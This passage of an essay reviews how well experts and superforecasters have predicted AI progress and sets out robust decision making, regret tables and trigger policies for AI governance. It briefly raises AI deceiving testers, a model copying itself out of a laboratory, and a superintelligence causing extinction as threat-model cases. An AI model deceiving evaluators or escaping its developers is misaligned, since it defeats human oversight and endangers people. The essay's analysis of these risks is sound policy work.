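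The experts' advantage didn't extend to other technologies. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

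Participants who did well on these questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-run risks than those who did badly. This record therefore gives no grounds for dismissing either the worried participants or the sceptics as bad forecasters. Forecasting skill could still be related to how people judge the risk, because 38 questions may be too few to show a connection. Suppose skill had a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of risk, and a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck. The expected correlation between scores and estimates would then be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations nearly that large.

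The experts did better on the AI questions, which are arguably the only ones that matter here. This is a fair reason to trust them more about the pace of AI, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. In the 2023 follow-up, both sides already expected very capable AI by 2100, and they found that progress in many AI abilities would do little to settle their disagreement.

### The expert panel and the surprises of 2026

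Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's test scores a year ahead. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark, but it scored about 50%.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The experts work in universities, AI companies and policy organisations. These three groups of experts gave much the same forecasts, but individual experts disagreed widely. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

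Mathematics produced the largest surprise. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous open problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

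In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared this and other forecasts with what happened. Todd, a member of the panel, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty around 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |
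| 23% of panel experts, 2025: AI nearly masters FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2030 | 94% correct by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most panel members: AI assists with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The number of misses in the same direction suggests a shared error, though the Navier–Stokes solution alone wouldn't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

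That error may come from a reluctance to believe that a fast trend will continue. METR measures the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such task was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, although analysts who followed the measure closely thought it was doubling every four or five. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Todd admits to a similar mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether a recent speed-up would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

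The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In February 2026, its forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench ranged from 2028 to 2033 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). By July, the institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on that test (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The panel's dates may still prove right, since they were for AI beating superforecasters, not matching them.

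Forecasts of the fastest progress are not always the most accurate. In one survey, forecasters expected AI to score 88% on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small collection of prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger's editors chose famous claims, so the low success rate may not be typical. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had recently been only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

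Forecasts also depend heavily on the question's wording. The institute first reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and the institute corrected its report. An expected share can differ widely from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 23% of the vote may think she has almost no chance of winning. On Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but the question counts only proofs that AI finds independently and a journal publishes after peer review, so it can resolve years after a problem is solved.

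Dates for human-level AI are even more sensitive to wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The same researchers didn't expect full automation of labour until 2116, although a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job.

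### How *AI 2027* has held up

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but each thought there was a better than even chance that it would happen later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the speed they predicted. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Their prediction of OpenAI's revenue was closer, at $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about $20 billion. With more data, they later raised their estimate of the overall speed to 75%.

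They graded their own work, and a different way of averaging would have given a different number. Still, the story matched events much more closely than most forecasts did, even though many readers had thought its pace absurdly fast.

Their own expected dates changed a good deal. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 within three months. By August they were also estimating this date from company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what task length AI must reach on METR's measure before it could replace the engineers.

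The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and three times. But if the estimate is roughly right, even people known for expecting fast progress underestimated how fast it would be.

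In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The reviews don't test that part. They give us a reason to take its writers seriously about the speed of progress, but the writers have no record yet on the separate question of what a superintelligence would want.

### Smooth curves and sudden skills

The most predictable quantity in AI is training loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that if developers increase a model's size and data together with its computing power *C*, the loss *L* falls roughly as a power law:

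*L* ∝ *C*^−0.05.

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. OpenAI later reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, some trained with only a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Sarma and colleagues count such "scaling laws", along with trends in hardware and investment, among the few inputs to AI forecasts that have real predictive value. No theory guarantees that the pattern will continue, but it has held over a very wide range.

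The loss is an average over huge amounts of text, and a model can lower it by learning grammar, chemistry or arithmetic, so the curve doesn't show when a model will acquire a given skill. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, while the largest did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and the 2023 open letter expressed the same worry.

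Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model succeeds with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
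| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If we record only perfect answers, a model that steadily gets more digits right seems to gain a new ability suddenly. Someone who had counted correct digits would have expected it.

The reply explains many of the early graphs, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A bank needs every digit to be right, and forecasters have to know in advance which steadily improving quantity to follow. That quantity is easy to find for arithmetic, but much harder for a skill such as deceiving a tester, which people may not have thought to measure in smaller models. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from smaller models, and found that scores followed a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the set-up could also alter the pattern completely.

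Recent results in mathematics show that an AI skill can improve very quickly and still be detectable early on. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026.

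Scores like these tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. If the odds of solving a problem grew at a constant rate between those two dates, the score would have gone from 50% to about 80% in three months. A forecaster whose timing was off by three months could therefore have missed the score by 30 points. Todd describes underestimating this effect by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, when it was as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

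For this reason, it can be easier to predict roughly when AI will master a test than what it will score on a given date. Even then, the test may not measure what people care about. Sarma and colleagues note that models often master a leading test within two years of its release, and that test questions sometimes leak into the training data.

### Effects on work and society

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been less reliable than forecasts of training loss. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed even though AI became good at reading scans, because hospitals still needed people to do the rest of the job. Whether a company replaces staff with AI depends on prices, laws, customers and managers as well as on what the AI can do, and no curve like the one for training loss relates these factors.

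The panel's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. They also expect the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. These forecasts can't all be right, but it's too early to check most of them.

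The experts disagree widely about the longer-range effects, even though they all follow the field closely and have seen the same test scores. A quarter of them think AI-discovered drugs will account for at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter think the share will be 10% or less.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that they were right. Someone who assumed no change would also have been right, so the forecasters' success isn't evidence that they can tell when a large change is coming.

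## How can decisions be made without a reliable forecast?

Forecasters have misjudged how fast AI would improve, and none has a track record of predicting whether a superintelligence would do harm. Governments and companies still have to decide what to do about AI. One way to decide without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but this doesn't settle whether to proceed with AI or restrict it if both could end in equally bad disasters. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed another method, called robust decision making, which involves looking for policies that would do acceptably well across many possible futures, even if for each future there is some other policy that would do better.

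### Starting with the plan

Analysts usually make their best forecast and then recommend the plan that suits it. This works well when the forecast is accurate and everyone accepts it. Otherwise, according to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or they choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

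In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Frame the choice. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt, and what they don't know.
2. Run each policy through many futures. Each future is one set of assumptions, and a computer model works out how the policy would do if they were true. There may be hundreds or thousands of these runs.
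3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails, by looking for what the bad runs have in common.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those conditions, and run them again.
5. Compare the trade-offs between the policies that remain, such as cost against the number of futures in which each one fails.

The model only has to show correctly what would follow from each set of assumptions, not which future will happen. This is less demanding than prediction, but still difficult.

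### A water plan and 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells wholesale water in a fast-growing part of southern California. In 2005 it wrote a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND researchers helped the agency test it.

They ran the plan through 200 futures that differed in climate, in the cost of imported water, and in how well the agency met its own targets. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

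Nearly all the trouble came from three conditions occurring together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported supplies more than expected. If any one was missing, the plan did reasonably well. The agency and the researchers then compared revised plans, some with a fixed 25-year schedule and others with regular reviews.

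| Plan | Futures with high costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan | About 120 |
| The 2005 plan, with a review every five years | About 30 |
| The reviewed plan, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |
| The 2005 plan, with every improvement made at once | Almost none |

The agency chose the plan that failed in 25 futures because making every improvement at once would have been the hardest plan to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the agency's choice. They could support it because the agency didn't ask them to accept a climate forecast.

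Most of the gain came from the reviews. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a limit it had set in advance. Planners call this an adaptive plan. The agency didn't have to know in 2005 whether the region would turn dry, as long as it would notice in time to act.

These numbers come from a model, and nobody can check them by observing what would have happened in southern California under a different plan. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, point out that the method is too new to have a record of good decisions, because the decisions it informs take decades to play out. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, also says its effectiveness still needs more extensive evaluation. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on whether the reasoning behind it makes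 sense.

### What would we have to believe?

The method can also show how much an unpredictable factor matters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In response, Congress passed a law in 2002 under which the government would compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it would cost or save taxpayers money.

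Whether the terrorism insurance law would cost taxpayers money depended on how much a future Congress would pay owners without insurance, which nobody could predict. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would pay them nothing, and estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND researchers instead varied the payment and 16 other quantities over thousands of runs. Only two made much difference: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The law saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. The two agencies would have reached a different answer if they had assumed almost any other level of payment. Congress renewed the law.

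To reach this conclusion, people only had to judge whether a future Congress would really pay nothing after a disaster, and many people thought that unrealistic. They didn't have to forecast exactly what Congress would do. Lempert and colleagues ask more generally what we would need to believe to reject one option and choose another, and we can ask this about AI too.

### A staged policy for AI

The earlier example compared proceeding with AI and restricting it. Suppose there is also a staged policy, under which developers build more capable systems in steps and take the next step only if tests of the last one go well. As before, the numbers are invented.

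| Policy | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | AI would prevent another disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Restrict | 40 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Stage | 80 | −200 | −100 |

Staging isn't the best policy in any column. But researchers who use robust decision making often judge a policy by its regret, which is how far its result falls short of the best one available in the same future. If AI is dangerous, the best result is 0, so staging has a regret of 200 and proceeding has a regret of 1,000.

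| Policy | Regret if AI is benign | Regret if AI is dangerous | Regret if AI would prevent another disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Restrict | 60 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Stage | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is staging. Maximin now selects staging too, because staging's worst outcome is −200, while the worst outcome for each of the other two policies is −1,000.

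Staging also makes it less important to know the odds. Let *p* be the chance that AI is dangerous and *r* the chance of a disaster that only AI would prevent. On average, proceeding is worth 100 − 1,100*p*, restricting is worth 40 − 40*p* − 1,040*r*, and staging is worth 80 − 280*p* − 180*r*. If *r* is zero, staging has the highest average whenever *p* is between about 2.4% and 16.7%. If *r* is 5%, the range is from about 3.5% to 35%. Suppose *r* is zero and one person puts *p* at 3% while another puts it at 12%. If they could only proceed or restrict, they would disagree about what to do, but they can both support staging without agreeing on *p*.

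A policy like this protects people against a mistaken estimate. Suppose a government's best guess is that *p* is 2% and *r* is zero. Proceeding is worth 78 on average and staging about 74, so a government that trusts its guess should proceed. But if the true chance is 20%, proceeding is worth −120 and staging is worth 24. By staging, the government gives up about 4 points if its guess is right and gains 144 if the danger is ten times what it thought. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main intuition behind robust decision making is that the policy that does best on our best guess may be catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

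### What went into the table

The result depends on which futures we include. If we leave out the column in which AI would prevent another disaster, the largest regrets are 1,000 for proceeding, 60 for restricting and 200 for staging, so restricting is the minimax-regret choice. If we leave out the column in which AI is dangerous, proceeding has no regret. Staging is the minimax-regret choice in the full table because the table contains both disasters, and someone who thinks one of them is far-fetched has no reason to accept that result.

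The payoffs matter as much as the futures. The figure of −200 depends on the assumption that if AI is dangerous, people will notice while the damage is serious but survivable, and will then stop. The figure of −100 depends on the assumption that a slower programme would still produce most of the AI needed to prevent the other disaster. Both assumptions are forecasts, though they may be easier to make than a forecast of the whole future of AI. Anyone who rejects them can reject the policy.

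The water agency had a similar problem with less at stake. Its analysts knew a good deal about how rain becomes groundwater, and the dispute was about how much rain would fall. Nobody has a comparable model of how a more capable AI system would behave. Running the AI table through a million variations on a computer could therefore show how far −200 would have to move before we should change our minds, but not whether −200 is realistic.

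### Counting futures

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust decision making, and the more basic one is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. Judging that one policy succeeds in more futures than another requires counting futures. An agency that prefers a plan because it fails in 25 cases rather than 120 is treating the cases as roughly equally likely, even though it used the method because nobody knew how likely they were.

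Suppose analysts test a policy of proceeding with AI against 100 futures. If they include five in which AI is dangerous, the policy does well in the other 95. If they include 50, it does well in only half. The result changes because the analysts chose different futures, not because AI is more dangerous.

The earlier methods that this one developed from had the same problem. In 1966, Martin Starr proposed a rule that gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and picks the policy that is best under the largest share of them. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed a measure of robustness for planning, and noted that using it was equivalent to treating the possibilities as equally likely.

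One response is to count sets of probabilities instead of futures. For example, we might consider every estimate of the danger from 1% to 30% and ask how much of that range a policy is acceptable over. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this kind of approach because weighting the estimates produces a single probability after all. If we give equal weight to estimates of 2% and 20%, for instance, they average to 11%.

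Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's objection, which treats the estimates as rival candidates, exactly one of which is correct. If the evidence is so thin that no single number is correct, the whole range correctly describes what we should believe, and the weights on it aren't probabilities. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because researchers in the field often write that the probabilities are "unknown", as if there were a true one to find. The reply also doesn't work for counting futures directly, because exactly one future will happen.

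Minimax regret doesn't depend on how many futures share the same payoffs. If we split "AI is dangerous" into accidents and deliberate misuse, with the same payoffs in each, every policy's largest regret stays the same. But someone still has to choose which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

The challenge therefore counts more against using the method to choose between plans than against using it to find a plan's weaknesses. The water agency learned that its plan was in trouble if three things went wrong together, and that would be worth knowing however many such cases the researchers had run. The likelihood of the failures mattered only in choosing between a plan that failed in 25 futures and an easier one that failed in 30.

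### Is "good enough" good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad also challenge the idea of settling for an acceptable result, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Simon justified it by the effort that searching takes. Someone who views flats one at a time may sensibly take the first that meets her needs, because viewing more takes time. But analysts who compare finished policies side by side have already done the searching, so they need another reason not to pick the best.

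The philosopher Michael Slote argued that people are sometimes entitled to choose a satisfactory outcome even when they know a better one is available. He imagined a dying man in a fairy tale who gets one wish and asks for his family to be comfortable, though he could have made them richer. This seems too permissive for policy, because it would let a government choose a climate policy that keeps emissions at an acceptable level over another that would cut them further in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating "good enough" as a minimum requirement, so that a government could still reject a policy that is worse than another in every future.

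Mogensen and Thorstad also draw on the study of elections to defend asking which policies are acceptable instead of which are best. They treat each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter names only a favourite, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of it, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax alone wins. When voters can approve every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will also approve the other, and the split disappears. Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a strong reason to ask which policies are acceptable, since anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

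The defence works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level, but RAND researchers usually define it by regret, which depends on the other options available. In the AI example, suppose someone adds a crash programme worth 2,000 if AI is benign, −5,000 if AI is dangerous, and 100 if AI would prevent another disaster. Its largest regret is 5,000, so minimax regret would never select it. But because it raises the best result for benign AI, the largest regrets become 1,900 for proceeding, 1,920 for staging and 1,960 for restricting. Minimax regret now selects proceeding, although nothing about proceeding or staging has changed.

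RAND researchers have defended judging options by regret, arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding disaster matters more. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and we found that nothing could have stopped it, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

A fixed level removes the crash programme's influence, but someone has to set that level. If outcomes of −200 or better count as acceptable, staging is acceptable in all three futures and each of the other two policies in only two. Raising the level to 0 makes staging the worst of the three, acceptable in only one future. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some voting methods need no such level and might be even better. The defence of satisficing is therefore partial, and where a disaster is possible, it is most convincing when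 people can agree on what would count as a disaster.

### Scenarios for AI

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that when society is changing quickly, experts who base their advice on predictions can lose the public's trust. Lempert recommends using several models at once, learning as events unfold, and working out robust policies with the people they affect. The argument is about social change in general, but it applies to surprises like those in AI forecasting. People planning for AI have no good model to run, so they have mostly relied on a handful of written scenarios, a simpler tool.

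In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of thinking. Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities and thought the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios.

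The four scenarios were based on evidence up to October 2025, and one of them assumed that AI would stay at about the level it had reached by then. That scenario is already out of date. By METR's measure, the length of the longest software task AI could complete reliably roughly doubled in the spring of 2026 alone. A government that used all four scenarios would at least have considered faster progress, but if it still gives the stall a quarter of its attention, it is preparing for something that can no longer happen.

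For this reason, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces a set of scenarios from 2023 that departments had used to test their policies. For the original set, more than 70 experts helped identify five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Combining two extreme outcomes for each produced 32 scenarios. The team removed those it found implausible, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

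Officials can't work with 32 scenarios in a workshop, so some had to be left out. But a policy that does well in five of them might fail in one of the other 27, and calling a combination implausible is a rough judgement of probability. The new set also has five scenarios. In the mildest, progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected. In the most extreme, AI outperforms experts at virtually all thinking tasks while companies racing each other neglect safety. The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, although it did predict that AI would keep getting more capable.

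In RAND's 2026 review of the field, Sarma and colleagues say governments should prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI the way defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan, without agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend investments that would be useful whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050: staff with technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. By contrast, strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if advanced AI is coming soon, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it isn't.

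Some people argue for preparing early because being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues caution that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. Premature rules also do harm that is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The investments that Sarma and colleagues list are a good answer, because a government that can test AI systems gets some value from it even if progress is slow. Testing and tracking make it more likely that someone will notice a dangerous system, but they don't make the system safe, and a government would still have to decide what to do about it.

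### Signals for changing course

The water agency had one clear signal, the gap between supply and demand. Sarma and colleagues suggest several for AI, such as a system that completes weeks-long software projects by itself, or AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, governments should drop plans that assume a long wait. The right signal depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what a system can do before its release. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, provided governments have already done the years of legislative work needed to deliver it.

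In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that, where uncertainty is high, public bodies decide in advance which incidents or abilities will automatically lead to stricter access, an independent review or suspension of a system. This would protect them against acting too early on weak evidence or waiting too long for better evidence. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal in a real organisation.

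Sarma and colleagues are more doubtful about automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that people will argue about what it means when AI crosses one.

That history could also support the opposite conclusion. If governments tend to explain away each milestone when it arrives, there is more reason to commit them to a response beforehand. But a badly chosen trigger also causes harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false alarms reduce a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that fails to go off lets harm build up unnoticed. A reasonable compromise would be to make only temporary measures automatic, such as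 a month's delay in releasing a model, and to leave longer ones to people who can look at the circumstances.

As Mengesha describes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. But they have no agreed response to some awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory and then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, power companies and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in particular scenarios. They might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could reveal, before an emergency, that two organisations were each relying on the other to shut something down.

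### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of existential risk as a basis for policy. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" instead calls for policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The main one is to build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

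*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives examples of measures that are worth having with or without advanced AI. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power companies find vulnerabilities in their software, and could pay researchers to report more of them. They could also require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. Criminals attack hospitals without AI, and someone could try to make a biological weapon without it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer these measures to restrictions on AI because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If a country relies on keeping dangerous models out of people's hands, one discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat that approach.

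Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strong, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of existential risk. In the AI example, suppose proceeding while investing in resilience is worth 105 if AI is benign, −800 if it is dangerous, and 105 if it would prevent another disaster. In all three futures, this is better than proceeding without the investment, so anyone who was going to proceed does better by also investing in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that governments have still done little of this because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may take only an order from the president.

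A reader of their original essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Resilience would help in that case, but it might not be enough. With the numbers above, its largest regret is 800, compared with about 200 for staging. For example, better hospital software would help against an AI system that hacks hospitals, but much less against a superintelligence with many other ways to achieve its goals.

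Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible also rules out too much. It would rule out fire insurance, because a family that knew its house would never burn down would be better off keeping the premium. Most people buy insurance anyway, because they don't know whether their house will burn down. The requirement would also rule out staging, which is worth 80 if AI is benign, while proceeding is worth 100. Rejecting staging for this reason bases the policy only on the future in which AI is harmless, just as maximin bases it only on the worst future.

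We could use the opposite standard and accept only policies that would suffice if the risk were very high. Probably only a ban would meet that standard, and a ban would be a bad policy if people need AI to prevent another disaster. So with both standards we can identify some policies that everyone should support, but not how much more to give up for protection. To decide that, people need at least a rough estimate of the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify to the public.

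### When the signal comes too late

Acting in stages depends on getting a warning in time. A Lawfare reply to Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even a flexible, wait-and-see approach could delay meaningful restrictions until far too late. It defended maximin for AI instead, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Yudkowsky and Soares would share the concern about delay, because they think tests on weaker systems reveal little about a system that could kill everyone.

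If they are right, staging is worth −1,000 instead of −200 when AI is dangerous. Staging is then no better than proceeding in that future and worse in the other two, so there is no reason to choose it. Yet its largest regret is 1,000, the same as for proceeding, so minimax regret ranks the two equally. The choice is again between proceeding and restricting, and it depends on how likely each future is.

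In practice, the warning might not come in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and no other disaster for it to prevent. Staging is then better on average than restricting only if the chance of a timely warning is above 80%. With an added 5% chance of a disaster that only AI would prevent, restricting becomes much less attractive, and staging is the best of the three policies if the chance of a timely warning is above about 34%. Supporters of a staged policy therefore need to defend an estimate of how reliable its warnings will be.

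This is harder for AI than for water because AI changes faster. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the longest software task AI could complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that rate, the figure would grow about fifteenfold between yearly policy reviews. Sarma and colleagues think that yearly reviews would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, and that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then. They conclude that governments should start at once with whatever they can finish quickly.

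A government can allow for its own slowness by choosing an earlier signal to act on. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, the length of task it can do doubles every three months, and officials need nine months to respond. The length will double three times while they respond, so they have to start responding when it reaches 20 hours. They can hold drills to measure their response time in advance. But the danger level and the rate of progress are both forecasts. If the length started doubling every six weeks, it would reach 160 hours after about four months, with the response less than half complete.
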